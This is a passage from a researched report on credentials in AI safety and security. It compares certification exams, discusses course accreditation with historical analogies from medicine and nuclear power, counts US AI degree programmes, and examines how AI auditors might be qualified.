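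Most of the conditions come from Cloud Security Alliance, IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, CompTIA, and the Institute of Science and Technology's *Professional Accreditation Framework for AI Practitioners*. The ISC2 entries come from Poireault. Some figures come from companies that sell training or exam preparation: Open Exam Prep for the AIGP's fee, ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+* for that exam's fee, and Training Camp's *What Is AAISM* for the AAISM's fee, length and renewal credits. A dash means these sources give no figure.

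| Credential | Who may take it | Assessment | Price | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISE | Anyone | 60 multiple-choice questions in two hours, open-book and unsupervised | $795, with the course | None |
| AIGP | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions in three hours, supervised | $649 for members, $799 for others | 20 education credits, and $250 every two years or IAPP membership |
| AAISM | Holders of either of two security certifications, CISM or CISSP | 90 questions in two and a half hours, supervised | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 to apply | 30 education credits over three years |
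| SecAI+ | Anyone, but CompTIA recommends three to four years in IT and two in security | Up to 60 questions in one hour, some of them practical tasks | $359 | Continuing education |
| ISC2's planned exam | People with four years' relevant paid work, or one of six ISC2 credentials | Pilot exam in December 2026 | – | – |
| Institute of Science and Technology's register | AI professionals at any of three career stages | Written report on competence, CV and record of recent professional development | – | – |

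Training Camp says candidates have 12 months after registration to sit the AAISM exam, but ISACA says they have six, so Training Camp's figures need checking before anyone pays. SecAI+ holders renew through CompTIA's continuing-education programme, according to New Horizons' *CompTIA SecAI+ Certification*. IAPP says its 20-credit requirement is annual.

The entry rules show that both issuers have security professionals in mind. An alignment researcher with ten years' experience could not take the AAISM exam without first becoming a certified security manager or professional. ISC2 waives its experience requirement for anyone who holds a CISSP, so a security manager who has never worked with AI could qualify. Candidates without one of ISC2's listed credentials need four years of work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity, and a year in at least two of the exam's subjects.

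In July 2026, ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) called for volunteers to help with the job analysis, write questions and take the pilot. That month Axios reported that trials would probably begin in early 2027. By October ISC2 was seeking 3,000 people for a December pilot, and Beale thought the finished exam might open as early as January if the pilot succeeded. A January launch would leave only weeks to analyse the results, remove bad questions and set a pass mark.

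The Institute of Science and Technology assesses applicants on their written accounts of their work in five areas: knowledge, ethical responsibility, communication, critical evaluation and professionalism. The areas are the same for technicians, mid-career practitioners and leaders, but the requirements differ at each of these three grades. A written account can cover a two-year project that no multiple-choice question could capture. Applicants can also exaggerate more easily in a written account than in a multiple-choice exam, so the register's reliability depends on the assessors' checks. The areas are so general that an employer could not infer from someone's registration that they know about AI safety.

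### How much AI safety the exams cover

TAISE is the only one of the six exams with "AI safety" in its name. In *Why We're Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program*, CSA's training director, Schorr (2025), defines AI safety as making sure that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values, and AI security as protecting those systems from attack, misuse and unauthorised access. But only one of TAISE's ten modules, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety", has "safety" in its title. The others cover subjects such as generative AI, ethics, compliance, cloud security and data privacy.

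Each module supplies six of the 60 questions, and the pass mark is 80 percent. A candidate could get every question on the safety and ethics modules wrong and still pass by answering the other 48 correctly. Theimer mentions no minimum score for individual modules. Nobody supervises the exam, so a candidate could put the questions to an AI model. On the badge site Credly, *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* credits holders with "advanced knowledge" but gives the credential's level as "Foundational".

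The AIGP mostly covers how organisations should govern AI. Its four subjects are the foundations of AI governance, laws and standards, the governance of development, and the governance of deployment. One sample question in IAPP's guide is about when a system is "explainable", and the right answer is when people can understand its input, output and functioning. Someone could learn that definition in a minute, whereas ARENA's week of interpretability programming requires far more.

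ISACA divides the AAISM exam into governance, risk management, and technologies and controls. It says the exam's review manual includes model training and validation, along with "privacy, ethical, trust and safety controls". ISC2's pilot exam covers six subjects, including secure design, incident response and AI threats. One subject covers testing, possibly for dangerous capabilities, but ISC2 designed the exam for people who secure AI systems.

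SecAI+ has the most detailed public syllabus. CompTIA (2025) gives 40 percent of the exam to securing AI systems, 24 percent to using AI in security work, 19 percent to governance and 17 percent to basic concepts. Candidates must examine evidence of attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and suggest defences. They must also know how to limit what an AI agent can access, which overlaps with AI control. But the word "alignment" appears only in the phrase "alignment with corporate objectives", and explainability appears only as one entry in a list of principles.

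None of these exam outlines lists interpretability research, dangerous-capability testing or alignment as researchers use the term, though questions on them may come up under broader headings. All six AI safety courses compared earlier cover both unintended goals and interpretability. A person could therefore pass SecAI+ without having heard of reward hacking, and could fail it after finishing any of the six courses.

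The exams may still suit the jobs they cover. A company that connects a chatbot to its customers' records needs someone who can restrict the chatbot's access and recognise an attack, and few alignment researchers train for that. ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, expects basic AI security to become part of most security jobs while a smaller group specialises, according to Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*. But a security credential, or the title "AI Safety Expert", is not evidence that someone can do safety research.

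### What a pass tells an employer

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a credential can be informative even if its holders learned nothing by earning it, provided that able people can earn it more easily than others.

Suppose a certificate raises its holder's pay by a total of $4,000. Fees and study cost a competent person $1,000, but they cost anyone else $6,000 because of months of extra work and several attempts. Only competent people gain by taking the exam, so employers can trust the result. If AI tools then let anyone pass at home for $1,000, everybody gains by taking it, and the certificate no longer separates the two groups. Once employers notice, they will stop paying extra for it. An open-book, unsupervised exam is especially vulnerable to this problem, and supervision helps preserve the difference in cost.

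Even a supervised exam will pass some people who aren't competent and fail some who are. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 30 percent of them are competent. If the exam passes 90 percent of the competent applicants and 30 percent of the rest, 270 competent people pass along with 210 others. About 56 percent of those who pass (270 of 480) are therefore competent. That is well above the 30 percent among all applicants, but an employer who hired at random from those who passed would still hire someone who isn't competent almost half the time.

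In this example, only 30 of the 520 people who fail are competent, or about 6 percent. The exam would therefore be better at screening out weak candidates than at identifying strong ones.

A pass is weaker evidence of competence when applicants can retake the exam. If everyone who failed retook it once with the same chances as before, 99 percent of competent applicants and 51 percent of the others would pass. The probability that someone who passed is competent would fall to about 45 percent. The drop would be smaller in practice, because people who fail once are more likely than others to fail again. The price of TAISE includes two attempts, and an employer who sees the certificate may not know how many the holder needed.

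The match between the exam and the job matters too. If an employer wants an alignment researcher and the exam covers cloud security, competent researchers may pass only slightly more often than other candidates. If 60 percent of competent researchers and 45 percent of the others pass, for example, a pass would raise the probability that a candidate is competent from 30 to only 36 percent.

### Evidence that the exams work

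To apply this arithmetic to a real exam, an employer would need to know how often competent and incompetent people pass it. The guides and announcements from CSA, IAPP, ISACA, CompTIA and ISC2 do not include those pass rates, or any reliability scores, or any comparison of how people with and without the certification later perform at work.

The evidence that issuers publish is mostly about what the exams cover. CompTIA bases its exams on workshops with experts and an industry survey. IAPP developed the AIGP's body of knowledge with an advisory board, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*. This is reasonable evidence that people in those professions consider the topics relevant, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because each issuer mainly consulted people in or near its own profession.

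Marks says that ISC2's pilot will also provide evidence on whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". With 3,000 candidates, ISC2 could estimate reliability well and find questions that disadvantage particular groups. To learn whether scores predict good work, it would have to track how candidates perform in their jobs.

An employer could run a small version of that study. It could ask every applicant to sit an exam and complete a sample of the work, then have specialists mark the samples without seeing the exam scores, and compare the two results. A year later, it could ask managers to rate the people it hired. The weak results for teachers' certificates in New York are a reason to test the exam this way.

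Official recognition is limited so far. According to Training Camp's *What Is AIGP*, neither the AIGP nor ISACA's AI certifications are on the US Department of Defense's list of credentials that qualify people for its cybersecurity posts.

### How research organisations choose people

Research employers and fellowships mostly judge applicants by work that resembles the job. MATS, a fellowship that pairs participants with experienced AI safety researchers, lets mentors set their own selection tasks. Neel Nanda, one of the mentors, has asked applicants to spend limited time on a small interpretability problem and write up what they found. ARENA's coding test and the "homework zero" for Harvard's course serve a similar purpose.

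Tasks like these show whether someone can choose a sensible experiment, notice that a result is suspicious and explain it clearly. These skills are hard to test with multiple-choice questions. Past projects give similar information over a longer period, though the reader must work out who did what. References from former supervisors can reveal whether an applicant is careful and finishes things.

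A work test also adds evidence to an exam result. Suppose the 480 people who passed the exam in the earlier example take a work test that 80 percent of competent people and 20 percent of the others pass. If mistakes on the two tests are unrelated, 216 competent people and 42 others will pass both, and the probability that a person who passes is competent rises from 56 to 84 percent.

These methods have drawbacks that a standard exam avoids. If a researcher needs an hour to mark each work sample, marking 1,000 applications takes about six months full-time. References favour people who have already worked with someone well known, and unpaid projects favour people with free time. AI tools can now do much of a take-home task, so organisations may have to watch applicants work or question them afterwards about their choices.

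A cheap, supervised exam could therefore be useful as a first filter, especially for applicants without connections. In the example, it would cut the marking by 52 percent, but it would also reject 30 of the 300 competent applicants. The exams now on sale test security and governance, so none is suitable for filtering applicants in safety research. Several fellowships could write a suitable exam together from the tasks they already set, and check it against the work of the people they admit.

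## Accrediting courses and teaching institutions

Employers who can't test every applicant often rely on where the applicant studied. This is reasonable only if someone has checked the school, and accreditation is the usual check. Accreditors also assess certifying bodies and audit firms, but this section covers only their assessment of teaching.

### How an accreditor judges a school

The accreditor first publishes its criteria. The school then writes a self-study, a report on how it meets each criterion, with evidence such as syllabuses, staff CVs and marked student work. A team of reviewers, usually teachers from other schools and people who practise the subject, reads the self-study, then visits for a few days to interview staff and students and check the evidence. A board then grants accreditation, refuses it, or gives the school time to correct particular faults. The school repeats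 the process some years later, because staff leave and courses change.

ABET, an American non-profit, accredits degree programmes in engineering, computing and related subjects. It accredits 4,863 programmes at 950 colleges and universities, according to Gulf News' *Liwa University earns ABET accreditation for engineering and IT programs*. Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual*, the criteria are minimum standards that a programme must show it meets. A programme is therefore either accredited or not, and accreditation can't be used to rank programmes.

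ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) has eight general headings: students, long-term objectives, student outcomes, continuous improvement, curriculum, faculty, facilities and institutional support. Most of these concern resources and procedures. Student outcomes are what graduates can do, such as design and evaluate a computing system. ABET's reviewers check how the programme assesses these outcomes and whether it uses the results to improve its teaching, but they don't test the students.

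### Whole institutions and single programmes

The Higher Learning Commission accredits whole institutions, while ABET accredits individual programmes. American students can use federal grants and loans only at institutions with recognised accreditation, so nearly all universities need it. Programme accreditation is usually optional, unless graduates need it for a licence.

Rice University's new master's degree in artificial intelligence has no accreditation of its own, according to KEDT's *Rice University to offer Master of Artificial Intelligence degree program in 2027* (2026). Chris Jermaine, who chairs the computer science department, said that accreditation matters less in computing than in other areas of engineering, and that Rice's institutional accreditors would look at the degree. Because those accreditors review the whole university, they are unlikely to examine one syllabus as closely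 as specialists would.

Accreditation also differs from permission to open a degree. Missouri University of Science and Technology plans to start a bachelor's degree in AI in 2027. The university's governing board has approved it, but a state board must also agree, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri S&T will soon offer the state's first undergraduate degree* (2026). Both boards have to decide before anyone has taught the course, while a programme accreditor decides later, when it can look at graduates' work. ABET accredited an engineering degree at Boston College five years after the degree launched, though it backdated the decision to 2024, according to Boston College's *Human-Centered Engineering program earns accreditation* (2026).

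### Medical schools and the Flexner Report

In 1904 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Medical Education, which soon began to inspect and grade medical schools. The council then asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching for an independent study. The foundation hired Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical training. He visited 155 schools and in 1910 published *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, now known as the Flexner Report.

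Flexner judged each school on its entrance requirements, teachers, income, laboratories and access to a hospital. Many schools were small businesses that local doctors ran for the fees, and some admitted students who hadn't finished high school. Flexner described each school by name, often scathingly, and recommended keeping only 31. He didn't measure how well graduates treated patients, but a school with no laboratory or hospital could hardly have taught scientific medicine.

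American medical schools were closing and merging before Flexner's 1910 report as well as after it. In *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the sociologist Paul Starr counts 162 schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 95 in 1915, a fall of almost eight a year before the report and about seven a year after it. State licensing boards were already demanding longer courses and better laboratories, which many schools could not pay for out of fees. Boards also increasingly turned away graduates of schools that the Council rated poorly. Flexner probably influenced which schools survived, partly because large foundations gave money to the ones he favoured.

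The closures removed most of the schools that trained Black doctors. Flexner found seven Black medical schools and thought only two, Howard and Meharry, worth developing. He also wrote that Black doctors should treat Black patients and concentrate on hygiene, partly to protect white people from infection. The other five schools had closed by 1923. Most other medical schools admitted few or no Black students, so aspiring Black doctors had few alternatives.

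*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the five schools would have produced 35,315 additional graduates by 2019 had they stayed open and grown. In 2019 alone, the number of Black medical graduates would have been 29 percent higher. The estimate assumes that five poor schools would have survived for another century, but some might have closed even without Flexner's report, so only part of the estimated loss is attributable to it.

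Money could have helped some of these schools meet the new standard. An accreditor of AI safety courses could make a similar mistake by requiring expensive computing equipment or well-known guest lecturers. Harvard could easily meet such a requirement, but a college with poorer students might have to drop its course even if the teaching was good.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission criticised the operators' training and recommended that a government agency accredit the institutions that provided it.

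The industry set up its own scheme instead. The electricity companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in late 1979, which began accrediting plants' training programmes in the early 1980s. In 1985 the industry created the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which brought together the companies' training centres, INPO's training staff and an accrediting board. The board's members come from electricity companies, universities and training departments in other industries. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nominates some of them.

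The scheme was voluntary at first. Congress had told the Commission in 1982 to set training requirements, but the Commission issued a policy statement that relied on INPO. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had meant the requirements to be binding. The Commission's 1993 rule requires plants to use a "systems approach to training" for nine groups of workers, including operators and maintenance staff. Plants can show compliance through INPO accreditation.

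In this approach, trainers analyse the job, write learning objectives from the analysis, design the training around those objectives, test whether trainees have met them, and revise the training according to how people perform at work. For example, the analysis might show that operators must recognise a valve that has stuck open. The objective might then be to identify the fault from pressure and temperature readings within a few minutes. Instructors would create the fault on a control-room simulator and test each trainee on it. If operators at the plant later missed a similar fault, the instructors would have to change the exercise.

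Flexner inspected what medical schools owned and whom they employed. Accreditors of nuclear training also check whether the training is based on an analysis of the job and whether the people trained then do the job well, which is closer to what the public needs to know.

Safety improved after the industry introduced accreditation. The average reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. However, plants also improved their equipment and procedures, INPO inspected their operations, and the Commission stationed inspectors at them. Every plant took part in accreditation, so there were none outside the program to compare them with. Training probably contributed to the decline in shutdowns, but the decline does not show how much, or whether accreditation improved training more than the companies would have on their own.

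Accredited training also did not prevent every serious failure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's operator had put off inspections and missed signs of the leak for years. Training can teach staff to recognise such signs, but managers still have to act on them.

### How many AI degrees there are

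Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, searched the websites of 569 American institutions, which had produced 86 percent of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors (main degree subjects), 89 minors (secondary subjects) and 118 concentrations (specialisations within another degree). At least one AI programme was offered at 249 of the institutions. Their tool used search engines and a language model. About a third of the links it first identified were wrong, so people corrected them and checked every programme's label by hand.

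The number of majors had risen from 62 at the end of January. The Los Angeles Times' *USC and UCLA bet big on AI* (2026) reports that more followed in the autumn, including new degrees at the University of Southern California and UC Santa Barbara. Muzny and colleagues suggest that concentrations are common because a university can add one to an existing degree, whereas a new degree may take one to two years to approve internally.

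These programmes vary widely in how much AI they require. In the 66 majors whose requirements Muzny and colleagues could analyse, compulsory AI courses took up from 3 to 42 credits of a standard 120-credit degree. An AI ethics course was compulsory in 37.9 percent of the majors and 24.1 percent of the 87 minors they analysed. The Los Angeles Times reports that nearly all the campuses it discusses require ethics courses, but it covers a smaller group of mostly new programmes and may count general ethics courses too. Neither figure measures AI safety teaching, because an ethics course may cover only privacy and bias, and a machine-learning course may include several weeks on reward hacking.

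### ABET's criteria for AI degrees

ABET has written criteria for AI degrees, but they had not taken effect when the 2026–27 academic year began. In October 2024 it made CSAB, the member society that leads its work on computing, responsible for AI and machine learning. A draft went out for public comment a year later, and ABET's computing commission approved a revised version in July 2026. CSAB (2026) expected the final vote to take place on 6 November 2026 and the criteria to take effect in autumn 2027.

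The July text, in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), requires at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing, covering seven fundamental topics that include programming, machine learning and the design of AI systems. The seventh topic, "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI", was called "Ethics and responsible AI" in the draft, before security was added. The criteria do not use the words "safety" or "alignment", and they set no minimum hours for any of the seven topics. A university could teach several weeks of AI safety under the seventh topic, or spend the time on data protection and leave safety out.

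The draft asked for 42 hours of "artificial intelligence (AI) coursework", and the July text for 42 hours of "AI and computing coursework". The change probably matters to existing programmes. On average, the majors that Muzny and colleagues analysed required 18 credits of specified AI courses, 10 of AI electives and 19 of other computing. The total of 47 credits would meet the July requirement, but the 28 credits of AI courses alone would fall well short of 42. The draft also listed programming and data structures as AI topics, so ABET may always have intended to count some ordinary computing.

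ABET also applies its criteria according to a programme's title. A bachelor's degree called "Artificial Intelligence" would have to meet the new criteria, but a computer science degree with an AI concentration might not. Gulf News reports that Liwa University in the United Arab Emirates already has accreditation for an AI concentration under ABET's information technology criteria. Students therefore can't assume that ABET has checked an accredited programme's AI teaching against AI criteria.

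A separate proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the techniques that every accredited computing degree must teach. ABET will not decide on it until autumn 2027. The phrase mainly concerns how students use AI tools in their work, and a student could meet the requirement without learning how to make an AI system safe.

### A degree named for AI safety

The University of Florida is developing an "Interdisciplinary MS in AI Safety", which it describes as the first master's programme of its kind. The two-year degree would combine three certificates of three courses each: one on technology and society, one on the technical and philosophical foundations of safety, and one on governance. Students would finish with a project for an industry partner. Only one of the three certificates is mainly about making systems safe, so the programme's designers take a wide view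 of the field.

The University of Florida has not announced any approval of its master's in AI safety. The degree would presumably need approval from the university's board of trustees, because the form proposing another new master's, in AI-driven hospitality, has a space for the date of that approval. The form, *Request to Offer a New Degree Program*, also commits the university to having the money in place before teaching starts. Approval would therefore show that the university can afford the degree, but not that specialists in AI safety think the course is good.

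Other universities include safety in a broader degree. The University of Chicago's master's in applied AI, which opens in autumn 2027, will have four required courses, including one on "AI security, safety and governance", according to the university's *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026). ABET's new AI criteria are for bachelor's degrees, so they wouldn't apply to either master's.

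### What an accreditor of AI safety courses would inspect

An accreditor could adapt the general headings that ABET uses and the job-based approach from nuclear power. The table suggests what it might check.

| Question | Evidence to inspect | A fault that should delay accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the course have a clear purpose? | Learning goals, and the jobs or further study they prepare people for | A course that claims to train model testers but never has students run a test |
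| Does the work match the goals? | Assignments and marking schemes | Discussion alone, when the goal is a practical skill |
| Is the marking sound? | A sample of strong, average and weak work, marked again by an outsider | Weak work passes without comment |
| Is the material current? | Dates of readings and a record of changes | Claims about current models that are two years old |
| Does the course treat disputes fairly? | Readings from opposing sides, recordings of discussions | Contested forecasts taught as settled facts |
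| Who teaches it? | Evidence of knowledge and teaching skill, and declared interests | A lecturer alone marks criticism of her own employer |
| Do graduates do well afterwards? | Follow-up tests or ratings of their work | No attempt to find out |

The sample of marked work would be the most informative item because it shows what the school accepts from the weakest students who pass. It would also be fairer than an equipment list to a small provider that teaches well. The accreditor should not ask whether students leave more worried about AI, since a good course may make some less worried.

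An accreditor would find it hard to judge whether a course treats disputes fairly. Someone who studies present harms might fault a course for leaving out bias, while a safety researcher might fault another for spending a month on it. The accreditor could avoid choosing between them by requiring each course to state its scope in its title or description, then checking that the course covers it. Accreditation would then certify less about each course, but students would know what the course covers.

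ABET and CSAB know how to run reviews, but they deal with degrees and took nearly two years to draft a page of AI criteria. Safety research organisations know the subject better, but they hire the courses' graduates and provide guest lecturers, and some share funders with the courses, so they would often be reviewing people they have ties to. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute would have expertise and less reason to favour a provider, though it might concentrate on the skills it wants to recruit.

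A new body to accredit AI safety courses could divide the seats on its board among researchers, university teachers and people from outside the field, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does with its accrediting board. It would lack two of INPO's advantages. Electricity companies had a strong reason to police one another because an accident at one reactor can turn the public against every reactor, whereas one poor AI safety course does little damage to the others. A federal regulator also backed INPO's scheme, while nothing obliges AI safety courses to apply for accreditation.

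### Short courses

ABET accredits degree programmes and the Higher Learning Commission accredits degree-granting institutions, so neither covers BlueDot's courses or ARENA. Relying on these two schemes would leave out much of the teaching of AI safety. BlueDot had 3,500 trainees in 2024, whereas 104 students received bachelor's degrees in AI from American universities in 2023, according to a Stanford report cited by Muzny and colleagues. Few of those students can have specialised in safety.

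The Institute for Credentialing Excellence accredits certificate programmes outside universities. BlueDot and ARENA would both have to add a final test to qualify, but the test would be useful even if they never applied for accreditation.

A greater difficulty is that ARENA changes its material too often for an accreditor to approve each new chapter. The accreditor could instead approve how the provider chooses, tests and replaces material, then inspect a few rounds of the course without warning.

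Groups that meet on a campus with borrowed readings and a student facilitator are too small and short-lived for a site visit. An accreditor could instead assess BlueDot, which supplies their discussion documents and facilitator training, and listen to recordings from a random sample of groups. BlueDot, which can afford to pay, would bear the cost, and a group of eight students could still start at short notice without seeking approval.

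### Peer review of syllabuses

Teachers could get some of these benefits from voluntary peer review. A teacher would submit the syllabus, the readings and one assignment with its marking scheme. Three reviewers, at least one of whom disagrees with the teacher about the field's priorities, would write short reports, and the teacher would publish them with a reply. At five hours per reviewer, this would take 15 hours of reviewers' time. An accreditation visit by three people over three eight-hour days would take 72 hours, and the school would have to write a self-study first.

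Reviewers could notice outdated readings, missing topics and assignments that don't match the course's goals. Before students complained that the Harvard course was uncritical, reviewers could have pointed out that most of its guest lecturers came from AI companies. But they would not see whether the teacher explains things well, marks fairly or follows the syllabus. A provider might also advertise that experts had reviewed its course without mentioning that they disliked it, so any provider that claims a review should have to link to the full reports.

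Asking for comments is not enough to get them. The task force behind the CS2023 guidelines got only two reviews of its AI chapter. Teachers may also ignore good advice. Muzny and colleagues could not find any university that had documented applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. Funders of AI safety courses could get enough reviews by paying reviewers, and could make teachers less likely to ignore them by asking each grant applicant for the reviews and a list of what changed.

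A harsh or narrow-minded review would do less harm than a refusal of accreditation, because nobody could lose permission to teach. Courses with little money could take part, and a teacher with unusual views could publish a rebuttal and keep teaching. After a few dozen published reviews, an accreditor could see which faults reviewers from different camps agree on and base its first criteria on those.

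## Qualifying the people who audit AI systems

Governments have done more to set standards for AI auditors than for people who teach or research AI safety. California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and a British consortium is writing a skills framework and a code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance. Customers and regulators often can't examine an AI system themselves, so they rely on an auditor's report.

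An audit can examine the system, for example by measuring whether its answers are accurate or biased. It can also examine the company, by checking whether staff followed required procedures. In the glossary Groves and colleagues use, a company checks its own product in a first-party audit, hires an outside firm in a second-party audit, and has no contract with the reviewers in a third-party audit. People sometimes call any audit by outsiders "independent", so a company can use that word for a report by a firm it chose and paid.

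### Finding faults and reporting them

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) as the probability that an auditor both finds a fault and reports it. Competence mostly affects whether the auditor finds the fault, and independence mostly affects whether she reports it.

Suppose an auditor finds 60 percent of serious faults but reports only half of those because she is afraid of losing the client. Her reports then contain 30 percent of the faults. If training and an exam raised her detection rate to 90 percent, her reports would contain 45 percent. If rules on independence raised her reporting rate to 90 percent instead, her reports would contain 54 percent. With both improvements, they would contain 81 percent. A qualification that tests only skill can therefore leave many serious faults unreported.

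An experiment shows how much auditors' independence can matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one, so better skills cannot explain the change.

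In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health to draw lessons for AI. They concluded that requiring audits would achieve little without institutions to support them, and proposed an oversight board that would accredit auditors. Accreditation would also help auditors get data, because a company has less excuse to refuse someone whom an official body has vetted.

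Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied how auditors worked in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They identified 438 people and 189 organisations connected with algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Auditors had no widely used standards, so outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim that its product had been audited. The paper recommended compulsory independent audits, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people whom a system might harm. It was more cautious about credentials, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and "potentially" their accreditation.

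### What auditors think they need to know

Three years later, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit AI systems, test models, write technical standards or run training and certification for auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of expertise: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management.

Technical knowledge includes enough statistics and data science to test a system and interpret the results. Legal knowledge is most useful when auditors can turn a rule into a test. If a law forbids discrimination in hiring, for example, the audit team has to decide which groups to compare, which outcome to measure and how large a difference matters. Risk management includes knowing when advice to a client would compromise a later audit. An auditor who has cleaned a company's data should not judge the quality of that data.

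Interviewees thought few people would have deep expertise in all three areas, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. This complicates certification, because a client who hires one certified auditor may get a good statistician who misreads the law, while a firm could cover every area even if none of its staff could pass an exam in all of them. Groves and colleagues suggest that an accreditor might have to judge the firm on its staff's combined skills.

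Interviewees agreed less when they described the work in detail. People from financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a defined procedure with known consequences, while others used it as convenient shorthand with clients. They also differed on which methods belong in an audit, and Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that all of them would call AI assurance.

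The skills an auditor needs also depend on the type of system. Auditors have fairly settled methods for a program that sorts job applications, because it does one thing and its main risks are well known. A general-purpose language model can give different answers when a question is repeated or slightly reworded, so its auditor must be able to design and vary prompts. Auditors of the most capable models may also need expertise in deception or in biological and chemical weapons. One interviewee estimated that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, a certificate in auditing one of these types of system is poor evidence of competence in auditing the other.

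### Who should issue the certificate

Nearly all the interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. Most thought that a government or a national accreditation body should support the scheme, since otherwise whoever set it up might put its own interests first. Two organisations, BABL AI and ForHumanity, already train auditors and certify them on their own programmes, a combination that the international standard for certifying bodies treats as a threat to impartiality.

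A certificate also helps clients only if they can judge its quality. One interviewee complained that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that they are hard to tell apart. A credential is also a poor signal, in Spence's sense, if the most able people see no reason to earn it. Experienced auditors may not bother to apply, because clients already know their work. If most holders are newcomers, employers may start to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience.

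Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, with tracks that might include technical testing, risk management and law. Auditors could add tracks as their careers developed, and separate levels could distinguish newcomers from experienced practitioners. The model resembles privacy certification in the United States, where a professional might begin with IAPP's general certificate and add a specialist one in healthcare. Auditors would also have to renew their certificates, as British registered toxicologists do every five years.

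Modules would be easier to update. They would also reduce the danger, which Groves and colleagues describe, that an auditor with a general certificate will wrongly assume she can assess a medical system and pass it as safe. But clients would have to know which modules their system requires, and a hospital that can't tell a technical audit from a legal one may choose any auditor described as "certified".

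Groves and colleagues call their evidence partial and warn that interviewees' organisations had different and possibly conflicting incentives. Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements, but they are too few to show how common each view is. The agreement on three areas of expertise is probably more reliable than the views on who should certify, since fewer of the interviewees stood to gain from it.

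### Audit laws without an auditor's qualification

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools to choose candidates to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias. The city's rules bar anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool from doing the audit, along with anyone who has a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The rules do not require auditors to pass an exam or have a degree or experience.

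The law specifies a measure called the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. This takes only basic arithmetic, which may be why the city saw no need to require a qualification.

Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed considered the impact ratio inadequate. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group but would be useless to the employer. A skilled auditor would notice this, but the law doesn't require auditors to test accuracy. Some interviewees still valued the law because it made audits more normal.

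The European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, sets stricter requirements for auditors. They must have "proven expertise" in risk management and proven technical competence. They must not have provided related non-audit services to the platform in the previous year, and must promise not to do so in the following year. The Act does not specify a certificate as proof of expertise, so each platform chooses and pays an auditor that it believes meets the conditions. One interviewee said the work had mostly gone to the four largest accounting and consulting firms because the requirements were so demanding. These requirements, meant to ensure competence, may therefore favour firms with large staffs over small specialist ones.

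The ISO/IEC standard 42001 describes an AI management system, the procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. Its companion standard 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit those procedures and issue certificates, including their auditors' competence. A national accreditation body such as UKAS can check a certification body against 42006.

ISO/IEC 42006 checks that auditors are competent to judge an organisation's procedures, but it doesn't require them to be able to test a model for dangerous capabilities. An interviewee objected that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". When a standard is that vague, even a well-qualified auditor will find it hard to justify failing a company that has done the minimum.

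### Britain's three options

In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government counted 524 companies providing AI assurance, with about 12,500 employees. It found some certifications for this work, but their quality was hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them. It also cited a report from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

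The government considered three ways to improve quality, each of which would check something different.

- Professional certification or registration would check the individual auditor.
- Process certification would check a method, such as a firm's procedure for measuring bias.
- Accreditation would check the firm.

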